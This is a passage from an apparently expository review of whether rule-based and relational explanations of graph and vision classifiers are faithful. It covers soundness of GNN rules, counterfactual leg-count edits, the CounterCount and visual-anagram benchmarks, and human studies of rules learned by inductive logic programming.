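Fidelity depends on the sample. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard. A rule is sound for a network if, on every possible input, the network predicts everything the rule implies. A rule is complete if it implies everything the network predicts, and equivalent if it is both sound and complete. For a network that accepts nodes with at least three red neighbours, the rule "accept if at least five neighbours are red" is sound but not complete. Morris and Horrocks point out that the rules from logical distillation aren't provably sound, because the trees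 are not equivalent to the network.

Morris and colleagues studied networks that predict missing facts in knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts about how things are related. They looked for sound rules without negation, which still apply after more facts are added. A network with negative weights may instead drop a prediction when facts are added. Suppose it adds 1 for each red neighbour, subtracts 0.1 for each other neighbour, and accepts a node if the total is at least 3. A node with ten red neighbours and no others qualifies, but adding 71 others brings its total down to 2.9. Enough other neighbours can outweigh any number of red ones, so no rule of the form "at least *k* red neighbours" is sound.

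In the experiments, no network with standard training had a sound rule of this kind, including one with a test accuracy of 99.66% on data that mostly followed simple rules such as "if *x* and *y* are in relation R, they are also in relation S". Morris and colleagues then trained networks in which they set every negative weight to zero. On six datasets generated with rules without negation, between 52% and 100% of those rules were sound for these networks, and accuracy improved on five of the six. But on two datasets that also used rules with negation, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 66.9% and from 83.3% to 62.7%.

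If a graph neural network has no negative weights, it is easy to check whether a rule is sound. For the rule "at least three red neighbours", it is enough to run the network on a node with three red neighbours and nothing else. If the network accepts this node, it accepts every node that satisfies the rule, because adding nodes and labels cannot lower the score. If it rejects the node, this graph is a counterexample to the rule.

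Whether a network has sound rules also depends on the explanation language. For the network that subtracts 0.1, the rule "at least four red neighbours and at most ten others" is sound, but the language needs negation to express "at most".

For networks based on means, a sound rule can still mislead by including conditions that don't affect the decision. Morris and Horrocks prove that if "at least three red neighbours" is sound for such a network without negative weights, then "at least one neighbour of any colour" is sound too, so neither the number three nor the colour red matters. As a node with three red neighbours gains more unlabelled ones, the rule still applies, so the network must keep accepting the node. But the average over its neighbours approaches that of a node with only unlabelled neighbours, so the network must accept that node too.

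Morris and Horrocks can also construct a sound rule for any single prediction by describing the node's surroundings, including a maximum number of neighbours. On a dataset about universities, these rules had 25 conditions on average, or 11 if the method first looked for a simpler sound rule. The simpler rules exposed absurd behaviour, such as one network having learned that everything is a publication, even though networks of this type averaged 91.5% accuracy on the dataset.

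Other recent methods still evaluate their final rules by fidelity. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, find a smallest set of features sufficient for each node's class, but then train decision trees on these sets to get general rules. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, object that earlier methods often measure fidelity on internal concepts instead of the pieces of the graph that a user sees. By their own measure, which uses those pieces, LogicXGNN's rules improved fidelity by more than 20% on average.

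One can also propose a rule and check it against the network on all graphs. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) considers whether a condition is sufficient for the network's decision, necessary for it, or at least compatible with it. In one example, a network recognises dogs in a graph where an edge can connect an animal to its legs, and the check is whether the network could ever accept a dog with at most three legs. If the network stores numbers with a fixed number of bits, a program can always settle these questions in principle. With a global readout, however, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME or its complement, which makes it far too hard to solve efficiently in general. Without a readout it is PSPACE-complete (*Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, 2025), which is still intractable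 as far as anyone knows. Searching only for counterexamples up to a certain size is easier, but finding none doesn't prove that the rule is sound.

Ghosh doubts that a trained network would follow a precise rule on every graph. For example, a network that recommends people is unlikely to recommend everyone who has at least three violinist friends. Ghosh therefore proposes calculating the share of all graphs of a given size in which the rule holds. But most of these graphs look nothing like a real social network. Each possible friendship exists with probability one half, and each person is a violinist with probability one half, so in a graph of 42 people a person has 10.5 violinist friends on average. Nearly everyone satisfies the condition, so the result mostly measures how often the network recommends anyone at all.

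## Whether the classifier uses the count or relation that the explanation names

A rule about eight legs can match every output of a classifier that ignores legs, as with the earlier classifier that only checked for wings. This can also happen when a classifier recognises spiders by their hairy texture, because almost every spider in a collection of photographs has both that texture and eight legs.

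The decisive test is to change the count, hold the rest of the picture fixed, and see whether the class changes. Suppose the rule "spider if it has eight legs" agrees with the texture classifier on 100 photographs of spiders and 100 of beetles. If someone then removes two legs from each spider, the rule rejects all the edited pictures but the classifier still calls them spiders, so the rule's fidelity on these pictures is 0. It's best to report this figure separately, because pooling the edited pictures with the 200 originals would give a fidelity of 0.67 and make a wrong explanation look mediocre.

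### Designing the test

Removing legs is only half of the test, because a classifier might use both the legs and the texture. A full test needs four versions of the picture, one for each combination of legs and texture. The table shows how four classifiers would respond.

| Picture | Uses only the leg count | Uses only the texture | Needs both for "spider" | Accepts either for "spider" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
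| Eight legs, spider texture | Spider | Spider | Spider | Spider |
| Six legs, spider texture | Beetle | Spider | Beetle | Spider |
| Eight legs, beetle texture | Spider | Beetle | Beetle | Spider |
| Six legs, beetle texture | Beetle | Beetle | Beetle | Beetle |

If the classifier needs both eight legs and a spider's texture to label a picture "spider", then "because it has eight legs" is true but incomplete. If either feature is enough, removing two legs from an ordinary spider doesn't change the output, because the texture is still there. The same classifier would still use the leg count to label an eight-legged animal with a beetle's texture a spider. An unchanged output therefore shows only that the count wasn't necessary for that picture.

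As with swapped patches, damage from the editing may change the output. One control is to erase a leg and paint it back in the same place. If that changes the class too, the damage is probably responsible. Recording the score as well as the class is also useful. If the score for "spider" falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the count affects the classifier's output even though the decision stays the same.

For relations, the edit has to move parts, as LIME-Aleph's swaps do, because masking them, as in the CoReX experiments, doesn't test their arrangement.

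### Scrambled silhouettes and bags of patches

Early experiments of this kind suggested that image classifiers made little use of arrangement. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) tested networks on two kinds of altered silhouette. The first kind was scrambled so that short stretches of the outline kept their curvature but the overall shape was radically different. The networks recognised these nearly as well as the originals. The second kind kept its overall shape but had a jagged outline, and the networks recognised these extremely poorly. These results suggest that the networks relied on small pieces of outline, wherever those pieces were. The scrambling result may not hold for every object, because the scrambled silhouettes included some that the networks had been especially good at recognising.

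In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a classifier that can't use the large-scale arrangement of parts. Their network, BagNet, detects small features and ignores where in the image they occur. With features of 33 × 33 pixels, the correct class was among its five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

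BagNet can still respond to the number of legs, since each leg can add evidence for "spider". But if the spout and handle of a teapot are too far apart to fit into one small patch, BagNet can't detect which is on the right, so "the spout is right of the handle" would be an unfaithful explanation of its decision. Brendel and Bethge suspected that ordinary deep networks make decisions much as BagNet does. BagNet's accuracy doesn't establish this, because a network can use arrangement even when local features would be enough.

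### The same patches in another order

More recent networks differ widely in how much they use arrangement. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 of them with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches. For example, the patches form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. An image generator creates both pictures at once, adjusting the patches until each order looks like the intended object.

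Doshi and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the network labels both pictures correctly. With nine classes, random guessing succeeds on about 1.2% of pairs. A classifier that responds only to which patches are present gives both pictures the same label, so it never gets a pair right. The table compares three vision transformers, a type of neural network.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Pairs with both pictures correct |
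|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 74.96% | 77.78% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% |

The first two networks are about equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but SigLIP recognises more than three times as many pairs. Accuracy on a standard dataset is therefore a poor guide to whether a relational explanation could be faithful. The best networks come close to human performance.

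Rearranging patches creates new edges where they meet, and a network might use these seams instead of the overall arrangement. BagNet's small windows also cross the seams, but it scored near chance, so the seams alone don't seem to be enough for the task. Doshi and colleagues also restricted the exchange of information between patches inside DINOv2. Performance dropped sharply when each patch could use information only from patches at most two steps away, especially if the restriction was in the middle layers. It hardly changed when each patch could use only more distant ones. This is direct evidence that DINOv2 combines information from distant parts of the picture.

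A low score is harder to interpret. All the pictures imitate paintings with a black paint texture on a grey background, so a network might fail because it doesn't recognise the style. Comparing networks on how often they get at least one picture of a pair right would help rule this out.

A high score doesn't show which relation matters, either, because a new order changes many relations at once. Testing "the trunk is below the eyes" would require moving only the elephant's trunk. Doshi and colleagues describe a more specific change made by Baker and Elder, who cut silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. This keeps most of the outline and changes how the top relates to the bottom, but it has no effect on a symmetrical shape.

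### CounterCount

In the largest recent test on counts, models give a number instead of a class. This test, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), covers vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Its dataset has 554 pairs of images. One image in each pair shows a familiar subject with the usual number of some part, and the other shows it with a different number, such as a parrot with four legs, a car with six wheels or a spider with four legs. An image generator made both versions, and people checked that the edited parts were clearly visible and that the rest of the scene had stayed the same.

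The main test is multiple choice, and each question offers the correct number, the usual number and two others. Under the published procedure, the options for the spider with four legs would be four, six, eight and nine.

Alzahrani and colleagues tested 16 models. The 14 open-weight models are Qwen3.6, Qwen3.8, and three sizes each of Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The other two are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.

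| Who answered | Normal images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

On altered images, the models gave the usual number 39.1% of the time and one of the other two wrong numbers 11.4% of the time, so 77% of their errors were the usual count, which simple miscounting would not explain. Average accuracy on altered images was similar, at 46.8%, when the models had to complete a sentence without any options. Gemma 4 31B had 64.6% accuracy on altered images, higher than Sonnet 5, although Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on normal ones.

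The comparison with people is a little unfair to the models. Each human answer is the majority vote of 25 people, all of whom had passed a trial in which six of the ten images were altered, so they knew that strange counts could occur. A fairer comparison is with models that were warned about altered images and told to "Count only what you actually see." Their average accuracy was 53.8%, still far below human performance.

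Spiders are close to the worst case. In the category for bugs, accuracy on altered images was 20%, and 73% of answers gave the usual number. Accuracy was 82% for houses and other buildings. Two other patterns may contribute to this difference. Accuracy fell from 69% when the correct answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Models also gave the usual number for 64–67% of images with parts removed, but for only 22–36% of those with parts added. A model may therefore be more likely to answer "eight" for a spider with seven legs than for one with nine.

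### Four attempts to make models look

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make the models rely more on the image. The table gives the average effect on multiple-choice answers about altered images, in percentage points.

| Change | Models tested | Accuracy | Answers with the usual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to count | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
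| Let the model reason before it answers | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Strengthen the model's attention to the parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Blurring is the most relevant test of whether recognition comes before counting. It makes the animal harder to recognise but leaves the legs sharp, so a model that counts legs should be just as accurate as before, while a model that recalls the usual number for the species should give that number less often. The result fits a model that recalls the number, but the effect is small. Alzahrani and colleagues point out that a model can often recognise an animal from the shape of its legs alone.

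The figure for attention is an upper limit because it comes from the best of 12 settings tried for each model. The figure for reasoning comes from two small and two large open-weight models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 answered without reasoning, and stronger models have appeared since, so current systems that reason before answering may do better than these results suggest.

### Animals with an extra leg

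An earlier test found even lower accuracy. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini pictures of 91 animals with one extra leg (23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five). They also used altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and grids of dots or lines.

All five models correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered images. On the altered images, their average accuracy across the seven tasks was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the answer that Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge or from the surrounding pattern. Accuracy was 2.12% for animal legs. The models scored 50.87% on the optical illusions, where the questions have yes-or-no answers, and averaged about 11% on the other six tasks. Vo and colleagues briefly report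 similar failures for GPT-5 and Grok-4.

The models didn't do much better when they only had to check a number. They correctly answered 25.11% of yes-or-no questions about altered subjects, such as whether an animal with five legs had four, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

Removing the background raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%, while the share of predicted wrong answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. About half of that fall became correct answers and the rest became other errors. This suggests that the models had some difficulty counting, as well as a tendency to give familiar answers. Some of the pictures were also hard for people, whose accuracy under time pressure ranged from about 45% to 96%. CounterCount is better evidence on this point because its counts are smaller and its edits are clearer.

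### Recognition before counting

Both tests measure whether a model can say how many legs an animal has, whereas an explanation such as "a spider because it has eight legs" is about why the model calls it a spider. The results suggest that such explanations often get the order backwards. A model that answers "eight" for a spider with four legs has probably recognised the spider first and then recalled the number.

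CounterCount's questions name the animal, as in "How many legs does this spider have?", so a model could answer "eight" without recognising the spider in the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues tested this by replacing the names with general words such as "animal". Accuracy and the share of answers giving the usual count hardly changed. Neither the reworded question nor the picture supplies the number eight. The multiple-choice options do include it, but the result was the same without options. The model most likely answered "eight" because it recognised a spider despite the missing legs, in which case eight visible legs weren't necessary for recognising it.

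This evidence is still indirect. The published figures for the reworded questions are averages over all subjects, and a model that answered "four" for any animal would also often give the usual count. A model might use leg count to recognise animals in difficult pictures, such as a dark outline seen from above, but not in clear colour images. It might also use the legs in some other way, such as by responding to their shape. The results also concern models that answer questions in words, not ordinary image classifiers.

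CounterCount's images would make a direct test easy. One could show a model both pictures in a pair, ask which animal each one shows, and compare the answers and their probabilities. One could test an ordinary classifier the same way, using only the pictures. If it gives "spider" the same score for four legs as for eight, "because it has eight legs" is not a faithful explanation of its decision on that spider.

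### Models that do use relations

Some vision-language models can classify by a relation or a count when familiar knowledge doesn't help. In *Matching Object or Relation*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) taught models a nonsense word with two example images. Both examples might show three objects in the order small, large, small. The model then had to choose which of two new images the word also applied to. One had the same size pattern with different objects, and the other reused objects from the examples in a different pattern.

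GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching pattern every time. GPT-5.4 mini chose it in 32% of trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 43%; both usually chose the familiar objects instead. When these two models reasoned step by step first, their rates of choosing the matching pattern rose to 83% and almost 100%, respectively.

The high scores could also have come from a clue in the shapes. Within each example, all objects had the same shape, and so did all objects in the image with the matching pattern, but not those in its competitor. A model could therefore have chosen the right image without noticing any pattern of sizes or colours. Minegishi and colleagues removed this clue by giving the competitor's objects a single shape too, and the results for the six models they retested changed by less than two percentage points. A relational explanation of a classifier needs the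 same kind of control, which removes another possible reason for the decision and leaves the relation in place.

They also tested counts. The two examples might be three red squares and three blue triangles, with a choice between three green circles and five red squares. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching number in 99.0% of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.0% and GPT-5.4 in 82.5%. The number of objects determines the class in this task, so the models can evidently use that number or something closely related to it, such as the total coloured area, which would give the same answers if all the objects are about the same size.

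### Relations inside the network

Minegishi and colleagues then measured how similar the activations for the four images were at each layer of the open-weight models. In models that usually chose the matching pattern, early layers grouped the images by object and later layers by pattern.

Similarity alone doesn't show that a model uses the pattern to choose its answer, so they also changed the activations. They ran Gemma 4 26B twice on the same trial, swapping the positions of the two possible answers between runs. They copied the output of one attention head, a small component that moves information between parts of the input, from one run into the other. Most heads had almost no effect on the answer. One head near the end of the network strongly supported the matching pattern, and one in the middle supported the familiar objects.

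Switching off the three heads that most supported the pattern reduced the accuracy of the model's direct answers from 100% to 50%, the level expected from guessing. This is strong evidence that the direct answers depend on those heads, though it comes from only 60 answers per condition. With those heads still off, the model was again correct every time when it could reason in writing, so it has at least two ways to reach a relational answer. "It chose this image because the sizes match" may describe both faithfully, but the evidence about the heads explains only the direct answers.

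### Counts inside the network

A model can also contain the information needed for a count and still give the wrong number. Vo and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read leg counts from activations in the image-processing part of the models, and it was right 95.26% of the time, but the models' own answers about legs were almost always wrong. As with the nose detectors in AlexNet, finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

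Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model to count the black stones in pictures of Go boards and ignore the white ones. The training covered counts of up to 49 stones in pictures and up to 99 characters in text. The model counted perfectly within these limits, but its accuracy fell to zero on pictures with 50 or more stones. On those pictures, it often answered 49 or a small number such as 5, or gave no answer.

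To test whether the model still detected the stones, Pang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict from the activations at each position whether a black stone was there. Counting the positions where the classifier detected a stone gave the correct total even for 120 stones. But this counting happened outside the model, so the result shows that the model represents each stone, but not whether it represents their number.

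Two further experiments address the number itself. In the first, Pang and colleagues masked the model's internal representations of one to five black stones, and its answer fell by exactly the number masked. This applies the counterfactual test inside the network, and shows that the answer depends on each stone for boards with up to 49 stones. In the second, the model had to judge whether a picture and a text contained the same number of items. For pictures with 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing, even though it couldn't state how many stones there were.

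The larger model Qwen3-VL-32B had a similar problem on smaller boards. Its accuracy dropped on boards with more than five stones and was close to zero at 15, while the total calculated from its activations was off by less than 0.1 on average. Pang and colleagues conclude that the failure occurs when a model has to turn the quantity into a word. So even when a model's answer gives the wrong number, the number of objects may still have influenced its decision.

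### When the model writes the explanation

A vision-language model can also write an explanation such as "a spider because it has eight legs" itself. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* evaluates such explanations for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and Llama 4 Scout. In each trial, the model saw one or five labelled examples of two to four classes and then classified a new picture. The pictures showed everyday objects, textures, flowers or pets.

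Average accuracy was 93.8% when the models gave only a label. It fell step by step as the required explanation became more formal, reaching 90.1% with description logic. Most of this drop came from Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. The average for the other three models fell by less than one point, so the effect of requiring an explanation seems to depend heavily on the model.

Another model, GPT-5 thinking mini, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, one of which is whether the numbers in the explanation match the picture. An explanation loses points if it lists five petals on a flower when six are visible. A score of 5 means every countable feature has the right number, 4 means at least two thirds do, and 1 means none do.

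| Form of explanation | Average score for counts |
|---|---|
| Free text | 4.68 |
| List of features | 4.68 |
| If-then rules | 4.37 |
| Description logic | 4.20 |

There are two reasons to be cautious about these high scores. Many explanations may contain no numbers, and the scoring guide has no category for them. The judge is also a vision-language model, so it may have the same weakness that CounterCount found in others. If an explanation gives a spider eight legs and the picture shows seven, the judge may also accept the usual number. Three researchers scored 192 trials by hand and agreed fairly well with the judge on six of the nine criteria, but pictures of flowers and pets with normal numbers of parts wouldn't expose this weakness.

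The judge compares the explanation with the picture, not with the process that produced the label. "Because it has eight legs" gets full marks whenever the picture shows a spider with eight visible legs, even if the model recognised the spider by its texture. The evaluation also found that a model could name a flower correctly while giving the wrong number of petals. In such a case, the stated number can't accurately describe what the model saw.

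The counterfactual test also works for these sentences. After a model writes "a spider because it has eight legs", one can remove two of the legs and ask again in a new conversation.

| New label | New reason | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | It has eight legs | The reason is false, and the model didn't need eight visible legs |
| Spider | It has fangs | The model didn't need eight visible legs, but the new reason needs its own test |
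| Beetle | It has six legs | The count probably affected the label |
| Beetle | It has a hard shell | The edit affected the label, but perhaps not through the count |

When a model writes the explanation before the label, as in this evaluation, a second test is to leave the picture unchanged, change "eight legs" to "six legs" in the explanation, and let the model continue from there. If the label changes, the written count influenced the decision. Such an influence is plausible, since written reasoning was enough to restore the damaged Gemma model's correct answers. But the model may have written "eight" because it recognised a spider, so both tests are needed to find out whether the legs in the picture played any part.

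## What makes a relational explanation useful to its reader

"A spider because it has eight legs" can be a poor explanation even if the classifier does count legs. It helps a reader who expected "beetle" but not one who expected "scorpion", because scorpions also have eight legs.

The philosopher Peter Lipton calls the actual outcome the fact and the expected alternative the foil. Miller adopts these terms and stresses Lipton's point that a question with a foil is easier to answer, because one difference between fact and foil is enough, while a complete answer has to cite every cause. Miller's simplified table of four arthropods shows how the answer changes with the foil. For a fly, it lists six legs, no stinger, five compound eyes and two wings.

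| Why is it a fly … | Conditions that answer the question |
|---|---|
| rather than a spider? | Six legs, five eyes, compound eyes or two wings |
| rather than a beetle? | Five eyes |
| rather than a bee? | No stinger or two wings |
| rather than any of these? | No single condition, but "five eyes and two wings" works |

According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), people ask why one event happened rather than another when the first surprises them because they expected the second. They often leave the expected event, called the foil, unstated. A program that interprets "why a fly?" as "why a fly rather than anything else?" has to give the longest answer, so it may be better to ask the user what they expected.

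### Negative examples set the contrast class

An ILP system gets its contrast class from the negative examples. If the positive examples are spiders and the negative ones are beetles, "eight legs" separates them and the rule needs no other condition. If the negative examples also include scorpions, the rule needs another condition, such as "no pincers". If the negative examples are all scorpions, the rule omits the leg count because it excludes none of them.

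Fidelity also depends on which classes are in the sample. On 100 spiders and 100 beetles, the rule "spider if it has eight legs" always agrees with a classifier that makes no mistakes. Adding 100 scorpions, which also have eight legs, lowers the rule's fidelity to 0.67. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the classes in the sample.

LIME-Aleph contrasts one class with all the others together, but its negative examples are rearranged copies of a single image, so they may not include the alternative, or foil, that a user has in mind. For example, if LIME selected only the three windows of Rabold and colleagues' house, every swap would still leave them side by side. To explain why the picture shows a house rather than a tower with three stacked windows, Aleph would need images with stacked windows.

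### From a rule to a sentence and a marked picture

Here is a rule for the house, in the usual notation:

```
House(x) ← Window(a) ∧ PartOf(a,x) ∧ Window(b) ∧ PartOf(b,x)
           ∧ Window(c) ∧ PartOf(c,x) ∧ LeftOf(a,b) ∧ LeftOf(b,c)
```

A binding assigns an object to each variable. If house *h* has windows *w1*, *w2* and *w3* from left to right, the rule is true with *x* = *h*, *a* = *w1*, *b* = *w2* and *c* = *w3*. A program can turn this binding into an explanation in four steps:

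1. Look up the image region of each window in the binding.
2. Outline the three regions and label them A, B and C.
3. Fill in a sentence template for each condition, such as "A is a window" and "A is left of B".
4. Combine the sentences and add the foil: "This is a house rather than a tower because windows A, B and C are side by side."

Rabold and colleagues illustrate the house with labelled windows like these. Finzel and colleagues also use a fixed scheme to translate CoReX's rules into sentences. But those rules have no variables for parts, so CoReX marks the regions of the filters that the rule names. For a misclassified picture, it can instead list the concepts and relations that the picture would need in order to satisfy the rule.

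A rule often has several bindings. A row of five windows gives ten ways to choose A, B and C, and marking only one of these choices wrongly suggests that the other two windows are irrelevant. The formula for "at least eight legs" has 40,320 bindings for a spider with eight legs, but they all pick out the same eight legs, so marking any one of them is enough.

"All seats are occupied" has no such binding when it is true, because no particular seat makes it true, so the program has to mark every seat. When the statement is false, the program can mark a single empty seat to show why.

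A marked picture can also seem more specific than the rule. For the tower of blocks, Rabold and colleagues draw a line from the cyan square to the square below it and label the line "on". The rule doesn't mention the lower square's colour, but viewers see it and may assume it matters.

### The ranking by bird experts

Finzel and colleagues asked four bird experts to rank four kinds of explanation by usefulness: a heatmap, a sentence, CoReX's combination of the two, and an official description of the species. The explanations were for networks that separate similar species. One task contrasted Brewer's and vesper sparrows with fox and song sparrows, and the other used four species of blackbird. There were 64 items, 32 for each family of birds. Each explanation seems to count as one item, so each expert would have made 16 rankings.

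The combined explanations and the official descriptions scored higher than heatmaps or sentences alone. Agreement between the experts (1 is perfect, 0 is random) was 0.70 for sparrows, 0.18 for blackbirds and 0.44 overall. Finzel and colleagues count anything below 0.67 as low, so the evidence for a shared preference comes mainly from the sparrows.

The official descriptions scored high even though a species description can't explain a particular network's decision, since it is the same whatever the network relies on. The experts seem to have judged how well each text or picture distinguishes the birds, which was their task, so the rankings may not show whether they understood the network. Testing that would require asking them to predict the network's output on new pictures.

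### Can people use rules learned by ILP?

Some studies test understanding by giving people new cases. They follow a standard the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A weak learner improves with more data, and a strong learner also expresses in symbols what it has learned. An ultra-strong learner teaches its result to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the examples alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that this standard makes the value of an explanation an empirical question.

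In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues ran the first such test of rules learned by ILP. They disguised the relation "grandparent" as a fact about invented chemicals and recruited 43 students who knew some logic programming. Of the 22 who first tried to find the rule from examples, one succeeded. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions correctly. After seeing the rules that an ILP system had learned, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test. The second group, 21 students who saw the rules from the start, averaged 4.33, so practice alone doesn't explain the gain.

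Students may have improved partly because they were more willing to answer. Five of the seven questions asked whether the relation held between two given objects, and guessing on those would give an average of 2.5 correct answers, more than the students scored without the rules. Still, the rules clearly helped with a concept that the students could hardly learn from examples. Quantifiers may be part of what made it hard to learn. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that people learning from examples were much less accurate on rules with "some" and "all" than on rules with only "and", "or" and "not".

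In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students definitions of four family relations. Definitions were easier to understand with familiar names such as "father" than with invented labels. Students who named a relation correctly also scored higher. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75 out of seven, compared with 3.08 for those who named it incorrectly. Asking students to think of a name first didn't help, so naming may be a sign of understanding rather than a cause.

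A definition's length was only part of what made it difficult. "Great-grandparent" takes eight rules without a predicate for "parent" and three with it, but the shorter version helped marginally at most, and only under the hardest conditions. "Ancestor" has a short definition that refers to itself, and only 32 students identified it, compared with 54 for "great-grandparent".

### Correct rules that made players worse

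Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that correct explanations can also do harm. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands and resources, and an ILP system learned rules for winning it. The rules count pairs, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty:

- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you exactly two pairs and your opponent none.
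- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair. Your opponent's reply must leave you with no pairs and in a position that you can win in two moves.

The main comparison involved 58 people with middling initial scores, half of whom saw explanations during training. On positions winnable in two moves, this half did better than those who practised without explanations (p = 0.028). On positions that took three moves, their performance fell after the explanations (p = 0.005). The explanations made no difference for immediate wins. They also had no consistent effect in three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, perhaps because many adults already knew the game.

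Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window": a rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than solving the problem without it. The rule for immediate wins saves no effort, and the three-move rule is too long. The explanation is plausible, but they estimated the limit on length from the same participants' descriptions of their strategies, so the experiment doesn't test it independently.

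The window is a good reason to give readers counts as ready-made conditions. "Exactly two pairs" is one condition because the learning system had a predicate for counting pairs. A reader can use "at least eight legs" immediately, but hardly anyone could use the equivalent formula written without a counting quantifier.

Breaking up a long rule may also help the reader. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) reports that novices learning to sort objects understood more when they were taught simpler concepts before more complex ones. For a bus, one could first explain "has an empty seat" and then define "full" as its opposite.

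### Explanations written by language models

In the most recent of these trials, language models turned ILP rules into ordinary prose. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, taught people to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault in an electrical circuit. They analysed the results of 144 participants, of whom 40 learned without explanations, 62 read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short ones written by experts. Participants then solved new circuit problems and two related kinds of problem.

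The three groups didn't differ significantly on any of the tasks. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first trial, those with expert explanations did better on circuits than the other two groups. This result came from an exploratory analysis of several subgroups, so a new study is needed to confirm it. The models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old by now, and newer ones might write more useful explanations.

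The problem with the ratings may be harder to fix. A high rating for a well-written explanation is weak evidence that it is correct or helpful. Language models used as judges rated the generated explanations higher than the hand-made templates from earlier studies, including the island game. Those templates had helped people with two-move wins, but the generated explanations gave no measurable benefit. Some generated explanations got high scores even though they ignored the structure of the circuit, a critical error that the researchers had to catch by hand.

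### A short rule with exceptions or a long exact one

A long rule can match a classifier perfectly and still leave the reader worse at predicting its decisions. Suppose there are two classes, the rule has fidelity *F*, and the reader applies it correctly with probability *a*. If the two kinds of error are independent, then

```
share of decisions predicted correctly = a·F + (1 − a)·(1 − F)
```

The students who had first tried to find the grandparent rule answered about 75% of the questions correctly after seeing it. A reader who applied a rule with perfect fidelity at that rate would predict 75% of the classifier's decisions correctly. With a simpler rule that has a fidelity of 0.92 and that the reader applies correctly 95% of the time, the reader would predict about 88% correctly. The simpler rule is therefore the better choice for a general impression of a classifier.

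A rule that explains a single decision about a picture must at least hold for that picture. It would be absurd to explain why a left-facing teapot was classified as a teapot by saying "the spout is right of the handle", even if that is true of many other teapots. A short general rule should therefore come with its coverage and some of its exceptions.

Exceptions can also be the most useful part for someone checking a classifier. In CoReX's rules for portraits of women, one small group of pictures depended on a concept that was an artefact at the image border. Finzel and colleagues prohibited this concept, and Aleph found new rules that covered all the previous examples except one outlier. They consider this an improvement. The new rules are more sensible, but if the network was responding to the border, they also leave out evidence of a fault, so the user should see both sets of rules.

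### When a sentence sounds more certain than it is

The explanation "a spider because it has eight legs" leaves out the threshold for detecting legs, the rule's fidelity and the pictures that the learner wasn't given. The word "because" also implies that the count affected the classifier's decision, which fidelity can't establish. LIME-Aleph's faulty rule for towers could be stated just as confidently.

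Some evidence suggests that readers don't correct for this. Ai and colleagues' paper on sorting cites a study in which people relied too much on an intelligent system even when its explanations were inaccurate. The experiments with chemicals, the island game and circuits all used correct rules, so they don't show whether readers would notice a wrong one. A test could use two classifiers, one that counts legs and one that only checks for wings. Readers would get the same sentence about eight legs for both, then predict what each does when a spider loses a leg. If they were equally confident in both predictions, the sentence would have misled them about the second classifier.

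Miller notes that a designer who wants users to trust a system may prefer a convincing explanation to the true one, whereas the user wants to understand the decision. Fidelity figures may not be enough to protect the user, because Miller's survey also found that people respond less to statistics than to causes. A sentence that reports an actual test may work better: "When we removed two legs from this picture, the classifier changed its answer from spider to beetle." It is easy to read and doesn't claim more than the test showed.
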